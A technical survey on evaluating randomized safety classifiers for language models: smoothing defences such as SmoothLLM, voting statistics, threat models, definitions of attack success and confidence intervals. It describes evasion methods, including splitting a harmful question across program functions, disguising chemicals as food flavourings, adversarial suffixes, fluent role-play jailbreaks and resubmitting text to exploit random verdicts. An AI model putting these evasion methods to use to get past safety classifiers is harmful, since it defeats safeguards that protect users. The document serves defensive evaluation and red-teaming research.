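# Evaluating randomized defences of language model safety classifiers against adversarial attacks

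## Safety classifiers that give random verdicts

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or moderation classifier, scores a prompt or an answer for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Developers run one alongside a large language model because training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every harmful answer. Some safety classifiers make fresh random choices each time they run, so they can flag a text once and pass it the next time. Such a classifier is called a randomized defence. Designers usually add the randomness hoping to make the classifier harder to fool. But randomness can also make an attack fail without making the classifier any better at recognising harm, and an evaluator has to tell those two outcomes apart.

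### Position and threshold

A classifier can check prompts before they reach the main model, or check the model's answers, but attackers can evade either kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how they got past an earlier system at the AI company Anthropic that used one of each. To beat the prompt classifier, attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the chatbot to put it back together. To beat the answer classifier, they had the chatbot refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Anthropic's replacement checks the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Red-teamers, people whom a developer engages to attack its own system, found 13 serious holes in the old system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is imprecise because it is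 based on only two holes.

Wherever it is placed, the classifier turns a score into a decision. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule: compute a risk score S(y) for the text y, and let the text through if S(y) is at most a threshold τ. The paper describes OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails this way. The rule can pass a harmful text (missed harm) or block a harmless one (a false alarm). Lowering τ reduces missed harm but increases false alarms. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue that all guardrails have this trade-off. For a fixed scoring model that is close to a truism, but a better scoring model can reduce both errors at once.

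Operating points vary widely in practice. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard that rereads a chatbot's answer after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. Anthropic's production system flags 0.05% of real traffic. These figures don't show which system is better, because the two face different text and different harms, but a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate that goes with it. For some guards, adjusting the threshold gives little control over this trade-off. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from one guard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, were at zero or one, and that limiting its false alarms to 1% reduced its detections to about a tenth.

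### Attacks and access

An adversarial attack changes an input so that a model gets it wrong, while keeping what matters about the input the same. In image recognition, the classifier mislabels an altered picture that looks almost identical to the original. To fool a safety classifier, the attacker needs a text that still asks for or delivers the dangerous content but that the classifier passes. When the classifier protects a chatbot, the attacker has to defeat both. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier attack that used only queries and worked against closed chatbots and OpenAI's moderation system.

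That is a black-box attack, in which the attacker sends text and sees what comes back. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and a full description of the defence, and can compute gradients, which show how to change the input to lower the harm score. For randomized defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the defence's random choices but not the values it will pick next.

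Two attacks on chatbots are common in this literature. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a white-box method that uses gradients to build a suffix, a string of odd-looking characters that the attacker appends to a harmful request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose until the chatbot complies. It needs only black-box access.

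### Why randomness looked promising

Hiding the random choices from the attacker seems like an advantage. A gradient computed for one set of choices may point the wrong way for the next, so an attack tuned to the first set may fail on the second. Designers of image classifiers reasoned this way in the late 2010s. Guo and colleagues, who dropped pixels at random and rebuilt pictures out of patches, called the attacker's ignorance of the randomness "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Xie and colleagues resized and padded each picture at random, and dismissed an attack over a large number of random choices as computationally impossible.

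Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack in 2018. The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues had tried left their classifier 32.8% accurate. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when it counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. It also reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%. The main tool was gradient averaging, which computes the gradient for many random choices and follows the mean. The classifiers had always been weak, but the noise had kept weaker attacks from revealing it. These results don't establish that randomized safety classifiers for text are equally weak, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as images can, but they give an evaluator good reason to suspect it.

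### Where the randomness comes from

Most designs alter the text before the classifier reads it. The crudest alteration is character noise. SmoothLLM, the best-known defence of this family, overwrites or inserts characters at random positions. Token masking blanks out some of the tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model takes as input. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes masking a fixed share of the tokens at random. In the paper's own variant, the model then fills in the blanks before it classifies the result.

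Random substitution keeps the text readable. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replace words with random synonyms, and *CluCERT* (2025) describes a recent method of the same type. Paraphrasing rewrites whole passages. For example, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that randomly picks a transformation that should preserve the meaning.

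Other designs add randomness without changing the text. Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token, and take a vote over ten noisy versions for each of the first twenty tokens of the answer. A defender can also pick one of several models at random to handle each query, which the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) lists as a "moving target defense".

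A verdict can also be random because the guard samples its output, as guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict usually do. Na resampled one guard's reasoning five times per input and compared the verdicts in pairs. Two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. These were ordinary benchmark inputs, whereas an attacker would look for inputs where the runs disagree most.

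A language model's verdict can vary even with random sampling turned off. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two models reversed themselves when they graded the same answers repeatedly. When the temperature, the setting that governs random sampling, went from one to zero, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and the verdict on one question still flipped half the time. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces that order to the other requests a server processes in the same batch. These small differences determine which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found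 this kind of variation across graphics processors and batch sizes, and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost removed it. OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). An evaluator who queries a hosted classifier should therefore expect some variation even if nobody designed the classifier to be random.

None of the works cited in this section documents a deployed content moderation system that randomizes its verdicts on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Anthropic's production system as a first-stage classifier that uses little compute, a second stage that uses more, and a way of combining their scores. They do not mention random alteration of the input. Vendors have reasons to keep such a feature secret, so its absence from these works is only weak evidence that nobody uses it. The nearest case, from another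 field, is a guard described in *Mind the Gap* (2026) for organisations whose members vote on proposals that then execute as computer code. The guard looks for proposals whose code does not match their description, and its deployed version takes the majority verdict of five sampled reasoning passes.

### SmoothLLM, step by step

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scheme that most later randomized text defences borrow or are compared with. The scheme wraps a chatbot and is not itself a safety classifier. Given a prompt, it does the following:

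1. It makes N copies of the prompt and alters each at random. The alteration touches q% of the characters, anywhere in the prompt: it inserts new characters, swaps existing ones for others, or overwrites one contiguous patch.
2. It sends every altered copy to the chatbot and collects N responses.
3. It runs a yes-or-no check on each response for a jailbreak, meaning content that the chatbot ought to have refused.
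4. It takes a vote. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, the outcome is "jailbreak", and otherwise it is "safe". It then returns one of the responses that agree with the outcome.

Because of the last step, SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken response if most of the copies jailbreak the chatbot. It therefore protects against an attack only if the noise makes most copies fail.

Robey and colleagues had reason to expect this, because GCG's suffixes turned out to be fragile. Unaltered suffixes had an attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests on which the attack works) of 98% against the open chatbot Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Altering a tenth of the characters in the suffix brought the rate below 1%. The paper's text gives that figure for insertions and patches, but the caption of the accompanying chart gives it for swaps. The complete defence, using swaps and more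 than six copies, kept the rate below 1% on both chatbots.

Not every attack is this fragile, though, and an attacker can choose one that isn't. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models. The prompts were written in ordinary fluent language and used role-play and invented scenarios instead of a suffix, so swapping a few letters leaves the request unchanged. On average, 13.33% succeeded with no defence and 15.17% succeeded against SmoothLLM with ten copies and a tenth of the characters swapped. On one model, Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 38%. The result is worse for SmoothLLM because the prompts came from public sources and nobody had tuned them to the defence.

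The same scheme can be applied to a safety classifier instead of a chatbot. The defence alters n copies of the text, the classifier gives a verdict on each, and the majority verdict is final. In SmoothLLM, the noise only has to break the attack, because the chatbot's training then leads it to refuse. With a classifier, the noise must break the disguise but leave enough of the harmful request to recognise. Losing some of the text can reduce accuracy even when the text is harmless. When Ji and colleagues tested plain random masking on two ordinary classification tasks, accuracy dropped from 89% to 84% on the sentiment of film reviews and from 85% to 82% on the topics of news stories. Filling in the masked words before classification brought accuracy to 90% and 84%.

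### Notation and a running example

Write x for the text that arrives and z for one randomly altered copy of it. The defence draws z from a distribution p(z|x), the chance of each possible copy given the text. One sample of the random choices is a draw. The base classifier f reads a copy and returns f(z), which is either a score between 0 and 1 or, once the threshold has done its work, a flag of 0 or 1. The smoothed score is the average over all possible draws:

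g(x) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from p(z|x).

The smoothed score is a deterministic function of x, but computing it exactly is infeasible for all but very short texts. A forty-token prompt, for example, can be masked in 2^40 ways, about a trillion. The defence therefore samples n copies (the copies per verdict), and this small sample makes the verdict random. Notation varies between papers. Ji and colleagues and *CluCERT* write g(x) for the winning class rather than the average.

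The verdict can also depend on whether a defence averages scores or counts flags. Suppose three copies score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 against a threshold of 0.5. A majority vote would flag the text by two to one, but the mean score is 0.38, so averaging would not flag it.

The running example is a hypothetical guard that makes 11 copies of a text and masks each token in each copy independently with probability 0.25. It flags the text if the classifier f flags at least six of the masked copies. A forty-token prompt loses ten tokens per copy on average. The method is attractive because a ten-token adversarial suffix survives intact in only about 6% of copies (0.75 to the tenth power). But masking can also remove evidence of harm. If a request's harm depends on three particular words, all three remain in only about 42% of copies. The guard may well still catch the request with two of them, but it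 has less evidence to use.

### What the vote does

Because f returns a flag here, g(x) is the per-copy detection rate, the chance that the guard flags any one masked copy. The copies are independent given x, so the chance that the vote flags the text is a binomial sum:

For odd n, P(flag) = Σ C(n, t) · g(x)^t · (1 − g(x))^(n − t), where t runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Robey and colleagues use the same sum for SmoothLLM, but replace g(x) with the chance that one altered copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the chatbot. They derive that chance from an assumption about how fragile the attack's suffix is, so their guarantee holds only for attacks that satisfy the assumption. A certificate, which is a proof that covers every change up to a stated size, needs a different argument.

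For the running example, a per-copy detection rate of 0.6 becomes 0.75 per verdict. A rate of 0.4 becomes 0.25.

| Per-copy detection rate g(x) | Vote of 11 copies | Vote of 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

Voting pushes every rate further from one half, so an attacker only needs to fool f on slightly more than half of the copies. Moving g(x) from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to turn a guard that catches three attempts in four into one that misses three in four, and adding copies then makes misses more likely. Even when g(x) is 0.6, the miss probability, which is the chance that one verdict fails to flag a given harmful text, is 0.25, and an attacker who can resubmit the same text has a higher chance of getting it through at least once.

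The sum applies to one text at a time, and using it with an average rate over many texts gives wrong answers. Suppose the guard flags every copy of half the harmful prompts and 20% of the copies of each of the others. Its average per-copy rate is 0.6, yet a majority vote of 11 copies catches only about 51% of the prompts, fewer than a single copy would. *Mind the Gap* reports a small real example. Its guard detected 93.2% of malicious proposals with one pass, from which the sum would predict 98.7% for a majority of three and 99.7% for a majority of five. The measured rate was 97.7% at three, five and seven passes. These percentages fit a set of 44 malicious proposals with one still missed at all three vote sizes. A single proposal is weak evidence, but a text that the guard detects less than half the time would tend to stay missed as passes are added.

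## Defining what the evaluation must test

"This guard is robust" is too vague to test. For the running example, a testable claim might be that an attacker will obtain harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests when the attacker has the guard's code and weights, may append twenty tokens to each request and gets ten verdicts per request. The claim must specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which security researchers call a threat model. It also needs a limit on false alarms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. An evaluator should settle these conditions, including what counts as a successful attack, before running any attack. The same verdicts can yield very different success rates under different definitions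 of success, and anyone who chooses the definition afterwards can pick the most flattering one.

### What the attacker knows

Most threat models start from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography. A system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, as long as a small secret, such as a key, stays hidden. In the running example, the attacker knows all the guard's settings but not which tokens it will mask next.

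A defender can replace a leaked seed (the number that starts a random number generator) in a moment, but a leaked method is hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues say that anything a defender wants to keep secret must be easy to replace, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness with a known distribution meets both conditions, but a fixed random choice may not.

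Suppose the designer drew 11 mask patterns once and applied them to every text. Each position would have about a 3% chance of being masked in six or more of the patterns, so a forty-token text would have about a 75% chance of containing at least one such position. The attacker could find it with forty queries by taking a word that the classifier always flags and trying it at each position in an otherwise harmless text until the guard lets the text pass. If a request's harm depended on a single word, the attacker could then put that word in that position. If the designer replaced the patterns, the attacker would need only another forty queries to repeat the search.

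The evaluator should check where the random numbers come from. If the guard derives its masks from the text with a public formula, the attacker can compute every future draw and search offline for a text that passes. If the formula also uses a secret key, the attacker can't predict the masks, but resubmitting the same text gets the same verdict. The rest of this discussion assumes fresh draws that the attacker can't predict. Even then, an attacker who has the guard's weights can run a private copy thousands of times and estimate the smoothed score g(x) of any candidate text without querying the real guard.

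Some evaluations assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for that assumption, and keeping the defence secret may add little protection anyway. MELON, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data a model processes, relies on a prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

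They also give the attacker ample computing power, because a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure. This matters particularly for randomized defences, because the attacker has to test each candidate text on several draws. If the evaluator keeps the computing limit used for a deterministic classifier, the defence may survive only because the attack now needs more computation.

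### What the attacker sees

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores and black-box without scores. Scores are numbers such as the probability that a text is harmful. An attacker who doesn't receive them sees only the final output, which may be a label or a generated answer.

For a guarded chatbot, black-box access without scores covers two situations: some services return the guard's flag, and others return only a reply. With only a reply, a refusal could have come from the guard or the chatbot, and an attacker who can't tell which one refused doesn't know which one to attack.

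When the guard takes a vote, an attacker learns much more from scores than from flags. Suppose rewriting a text lowers its per-copy detection rate from 0.9 to 0.8. If the guard returns how many of its 11 copies it flagged, the average count falls from 9.9 to 8.8, and the attacker can detect the drop with a few repeated queries. If it returns only the verdict, the attacker sees a flag about 99% of the time either way. When the detection rate is closer to one half, the verdict changes often enough to guide the search.

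Hiding more of the output may still do little to stop a persistent attacker. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had one language model attack another, with up to ten attempts at each of 100 harmful tasks. Against an undefended chatbot, the attacker succeeded on 72 tasks when it could read the replies and on 70 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Against their strongest defence, it succeeded on 48 and 41 tasks respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 100 tasks the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from hiding replies.

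An evaluator should test the defence with the access that the deployed system gives attackers, and with white-box access as well. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But one failed white-box attack doesn't show that black-box attacks will fail. A gradient attack may fail because the noise spoiled its gradients, while an attacker who uses no gradients gets through by rewording the request.

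### What counts as success

Evaluators have turned a randomized classifier's miss probability, p, into a success rate in at least three ways:

- **One miss in N tries.** The attack succeeds if any of N verdicts fails to flag the text, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use this definition for image classifiers. Their attacker resubmits the same image and needs to see only the final label.
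- **A miss on every one of r repeats.** The probability is p^r. Athalye and colleagues used this definition with r = 10.
- **The mean miss rate.** This is p averaged over the test texts, the share that would get through if each were submitted once.

The made-up results below show how much the three can differ. An attack has produced 100 texts, all still harmful. The randomized guard misses some of them much more often than others. The deterministic guard always misses the same 18. Each entry is the expected number of successes.

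| Texts | Miss probability | One verdict each | At least one miss in 10 | Misses on all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| **Randomized guard, all 100** | | **18** | **55** | **3** |
| **Deterministic guard, all 100** | | **18** | **18** | **18** |

The two guards have the same mean miss rate, but the randomized guard looks six times better if an attack counts as successful only when the guard misses it ten times out of ten, and three times worse if one miss in ten is enough.

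The right definition depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs only one miss, so an evaluator should count retries. Someone who publishes a jailbreak for others to use once each cares about the average miss rate. Requiring a miss every time suits an attacker who has to pass many checks in a row, for example when a guard rereads a long answer after every sentence. Because this standard is harder for an attack to meet, it also suits a researcher who wants to show beyond doubt that a defence is broken, but a developer shouldn't use it to show that a defence works.

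Some published comparisons are misleading because they mix definitions of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier paper that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The figure for the new attack was based on 392 answers per request, generated across 49 chatbot settings, from which a scoring model picked the most harmful. The figure for GCG was based on one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each draw, the chance of getting at least one in 392 draws is 98%, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

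The definition can also change which defence looks best. Bayoumi and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences on the same chatbot. With a fixed set of prompts, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the first defence and 7.0% against the second. When the attacker had ten attempts and could reword the prompt each time, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%.

### The classifier alone, or the classifier and the chatbot

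A text that gets past the classifier is useful to the attacker only if it still does harm. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attack as completely successful only if the guardrail allows the prompt or answer and the chatbot's answer is harmful. They measure the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that succeed completely. An evaluator needs the first measure to assess the classifier and the second to assess how well the whole system protects users.

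When a guard checks only the prompt, its random choices are usually independent of the chatbot's. If the guard misses a text with probability 0.25 and the chatbot answers it harmfully with probability 0.4, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. This multiplication works for a single text but not for rates averaged over many texts. If half the attack texts always pass the guard and only the other half ever get harmful answers, which they always do, both rates are 50%, yet every attack fails because the guard blocks all the texts in that second half. A guard that checks answers must be tested together with the chatbot even for a single text, because its probability of missing a harmful answer depends on which answer the chatbot gives.

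Attacking a chatbot and its guard together needn't be much harder than attacking one of them. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests an attack that searches for a twenty-token suffix to make the chatbot begin a harmful answer and lower the guard's score. After 200 steps on each of 50 harmful prompts, WildGuard, a guard separate from the chatbot, still flagged 11, and the other separate guards flagged at most one each. The paper's own detector, which uses the chatbot's probabilities for the first token of its answer, flagged 24. One explanation is that a separate guard lets the attacker pursue the two aims largely independently, whereas changing the chatbot's probabilities enough to evade the detector may also spoil the answer. These counts cover only detection, so some undetected prompts may not have produced a harmful answer.

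On a social platform, the harm lies in what people read rather than in a chatbot's response. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part rule to moderation of Chinese-language posts. A language model rewrote 5,002 real posts that moderation had missed, using the moderator's verdicts as feedback over twelve rounds. A comparison step scored how recognisable the harm remained, from 0 to 1. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and it scored at least 0.5. Without the second condition, an attack could score well just by making the posts harmless. The average success rate was 80.3% across seven leading language models acting as moderators.

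That condition is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. Jian and colleagues used the same language model to rewrite the posts and to score them. When people checked a sample, they found that about one in six of the rewrites that had met the 0.5 mark fell short, although in most disagreements the model had understated the harm. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly accepts a share T of successes but wrongly accepts a share F of failures, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α). For two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, the measured rate could be 60% on one (T = 0.9, F = 0.3) and 46% on the other (T = 0.76, F = 0.16). An evaluator should therefore check the judge by hand on each system, and shouldn't use the classifier under test as the judge.

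The harmful answers that a jailbreak produces may be of poor quality. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers and then jailbroke them, which reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. But defenders can't count on such a loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Some attacks that often evaded Anthropic's classifier reduced the model's capability by about a third, but the best attack hardly reduced it.

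### What the attacker may write

The narrowest common rule lets the attacker only append a suffix. The harmful request stays in the prompt word for word, so there is little doubt about what is being requested. A wider rule allows a limited number of edits anywhere in the text. Certificates use this kind of rule because it defines exactly which texts are permitted. But a single edit can make a request harmless, for instance by replacing the name of a poison with that of a spice.

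Free rewriting, which allows any change that keeps the text harmful, comes closest to what people do. Carlini and colleagues describe the same situation for malicious software, where an attacker can change a program freely as long as it still does its damage. However, evaluators cannot list every permitted text, and a judge must check that each text that gets past the classifier is still harmful.

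Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the threat model that a defence's designers stated. If the designers claimed resistance to twenty-token suffixes, a successful paraphrase attack doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that the claim is too narrow for many uses. An evaluator should therefore test both kinds of attack and report the results separately.

### An audit of six defences

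The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues found no benefit on average from SmoothLLM against fluent jailbreaks, and it tested five other defences in the same way. For each one, they wrote down the assumption it relies on, asked whether a fluent role-play prompt could satisfy that assumption, and predicted what the results would look like if it couldn't. They fixed the predictions before looking at the results. The full study has 13,800 records from six open-weight chatbots with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

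| Defence | Assumption about attacks | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM (random character changes, then a vote) | A suffix carries the attack and breaks when characters change | 15.17% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing (random masking and refilling, then a vote) | Refilling the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning | 10.66% |
| Semantic Smoothing (rewrites, then a vote) | Rewrites that keep the meaning break the attack | 16.00% |
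| Erase-and-Check (deletes tokens from the end and checks the rest) | The attack is a short suffix | 13.16% |
| Perplexity filter (flags text that is improbable under a language model) | Attacks look like gibberish | 11.53% |
| Conversation monitor (adds up evidence of harm over several turns) | Harmful turns raise the score early enough to stop the chat | 42.10%, on separate multi-turn attacks |

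Several of the predictions closely fit the results. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as one would expect if the harm is spread through the text. The perplexity test raised no alarm in 3,000 records. The conversation monitor flagged only 12% of successful jailbreaks, and 15% of the conversations that had not led to a jailbreak. Self-Denoised Smoothing cut the success rate on the chatbot Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, but on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a model asked to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt tends to rebuild the role-play.

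The averages don't show how little of the data can reveal an effect. Even without a defence, four of the six chatbots refused all 100 single-turn prompts, so no defence could improve their results on them. If the test had used only those four, any defence that left their answers unchanged would have received a perfect score.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that defences sometimes make a chatbot less safe, because attacks succeeded more often against 11 of the 30 single-turn combinations of defence and chatbot than against the same chatbot undefended. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter, as described, can only block prompts, so they can't cause a harmful answer. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Something else must have caused those rises, perhaps variation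 between runs or errors by the judge, and it could have caused some of the other nine. The largest rise, 14 points on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03 before correcting for the 30 comparisons.

Because the audit's attacker didn't try to adapt to the defences, an informed attacker should do at least as well. The results don't refute the designers' formal guarantees, which cover only attacks that meet the stated conditions. The perplexity filter's designers had warned that it misses prompts written by people.

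An evaluator can apply the same method to the masking guard, which relies on a harmful text remaining recognisable in more than half of its masked copies. If an attacker can rewrite a request so that masking a quarter of its tokens usually hides the harm, a vote over 101 copies should miss the request more often than a vote over 11. The evaluator can record that prediction before the first attack and then check it.

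## Sample sizes and error bars for random verdicts

To test a prediction that a vote over 101 copies will miss a request more often than a vote over 11, an evaluator needs enough verdicts to tell a real difference from luck. The measured miss rate varies with the test set, because some requests are harder to catch than others; with the defence's random choices, which change from call to call; and with the judge's mistakes, which may not recur on a second reading. More requests, more verdicts and more checks on the judge each reduce a different part of the error, so it helps to find out which part is largest before deciding what to add.

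### Requests and repeats

Suppose the evaluator tests R requests, each already rewritten by the attack, and collects r verdicts on each. Request i has its own miss probability p_i. The estimated miss rate is the share of misses among all R × r verdicts, and its variance is

Var = B/R + W/(R × r).

B is the variance of p_i from one request to another, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single verdict on a fixed request. More requests shrink both terms, but more repeats shrink only W/(R × r). The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is a rough 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of such experiments.

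In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies this formula to language model tests in general and advises repeating each question until W/r is small compared with B. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

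The made-up guard from earlier has a miss probability of 0.02 on half the attack texts, 0.20 on 40% of them and 0.90 on the other 10%. Its mean miss rate is 18%, the variance between texts (B) is 0.065 and the average variance within a text (W) is 0.083. With 100 attack texts, the standard error of the estimated miss rate is 3.8 percentage points with one verdict per text, 2.7 with ten and 2.5 with an unlimited number.

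If adding a request took no extra computing, one verdict per request would always be best. A thousand verdicts on 1,000 requests give a standard error of 1.2 points, less than half the standard error from 1,000 verdicts on 100 requests. But each request needs its own attack, and building one can take far more computing than a verdict. If adding a request takes as much computing as c verdicts, the best number of repeats is √(c × W/B), or about 11 when c = 100. The table shows what is possible with the computing needed for 11,000 verdicts.

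| Verdicts per request | Requests within budget | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 55 | 3.5 points |

Anything from 5 to 20 verdicts per request does almost as well as 11. A pilot of a few dozen requests with ten verdicts each is enough for a rough estimate of B and W. If q_i is the observed miss rate on request i over r verdicts, W is roughly the average of q_i(1 − q_i) × r/(r − 1), and B is roughly the variance of the q_i minus W/r.

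A common mistake is to treat all the verdicts as independent. For 100 requests with ten verdicts each, that would give a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 2.7. Miller's remedy is to compute one miss rate per request, take the standard deviation of those 100 rates and divide it by √100. The result includes both the variation between requests and the variation between verdicts on the same request.

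The right error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only these 100 requests matter, B/R drops out and the standard error falls to 0.9 points. The resulting interval is valid only for those 100 requests, and most claims about a guard are meant to cover untested requests too.

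Repeated tests matter more when the evaluator needs the miss probability of each text and not just the average. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently chatbots refuse the same request, recommends at least three samples per prompt. A single test agreed with the result of repeated tests 98.7% of the time when the models always picked their most likely next word, but only 90.3% at temperature one. Three samples may show whether a chatbot usually refuses, but they can't measure a small miss probability. A text that gets through one time in five would fail all three attempts about half the time. Estimating a rate over many attempts from a few is harder still. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), simple extrapolation from 5 trials to 60 gave average errors of 13 to 15 points.

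An evaluator who runs the guard can estimate its miss probability more precisely by recording how many copies it flagged for each verdict. Suppose the masking guard flags 80% of the copies of a text, so that its vote of 11 misses the text 1.2% of the time. After 100 verdicts, counting misses estimates that probability with a standard error of 1.1 points, almost as large as the probability. But those verdicts contain 1,100 decisions on individual copies. Estimating g(x) from these decisions and putting it into the binomial sum gives a standard error of about 0.35 points. Counting misses would take more than 900 verdicts to match that. The method works only if the copies are independent and the guard decides by counting flags.

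Fixing the random seed would also stop the verdicts from changing, but it would test a different guard. Every p_i would become 0 or 1, and all the variance would move into B, where repeats can't reduce it. Miller likewise warns against lowering a model's temperature to get steadier scores. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

### Zero misses in 300 calls

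If a strong guard misses nothing during a test, the usual standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the miss rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise the usual intervals for this and show that they are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

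The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids the problem by using the probabilities of each count directly. For s misses in c independent calls, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of s or fewer misses is 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which the chance of s or more misses is 2.5%, or zero when s is zero.

With no misses in 300 calls, the evaluator usually wants only an upper bound and can put the whole 5% on that side. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^300, so the bound solves

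(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If 300 calls produce no misses, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss probability is about 1%, and the two-sided 95% interval extends to 1.2%. When there are no misses, the one-sided bound is roughly three divided by the number of calls, so showing that the miss probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls without a miss. One miss in 300 calls would raise the one-sided bound to 1.6%.

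The bound's meaning depends on how the evaluator divided the 300 calls among texts. If all the calls used one text, that text's miss probability is below about 1%, but the test doesn't measure the guard's miss probability on other texts. If the calls used 300 separate requests, the average miss rate for requests of that kind is below about 1%, although the guard may still miss a few of them often.

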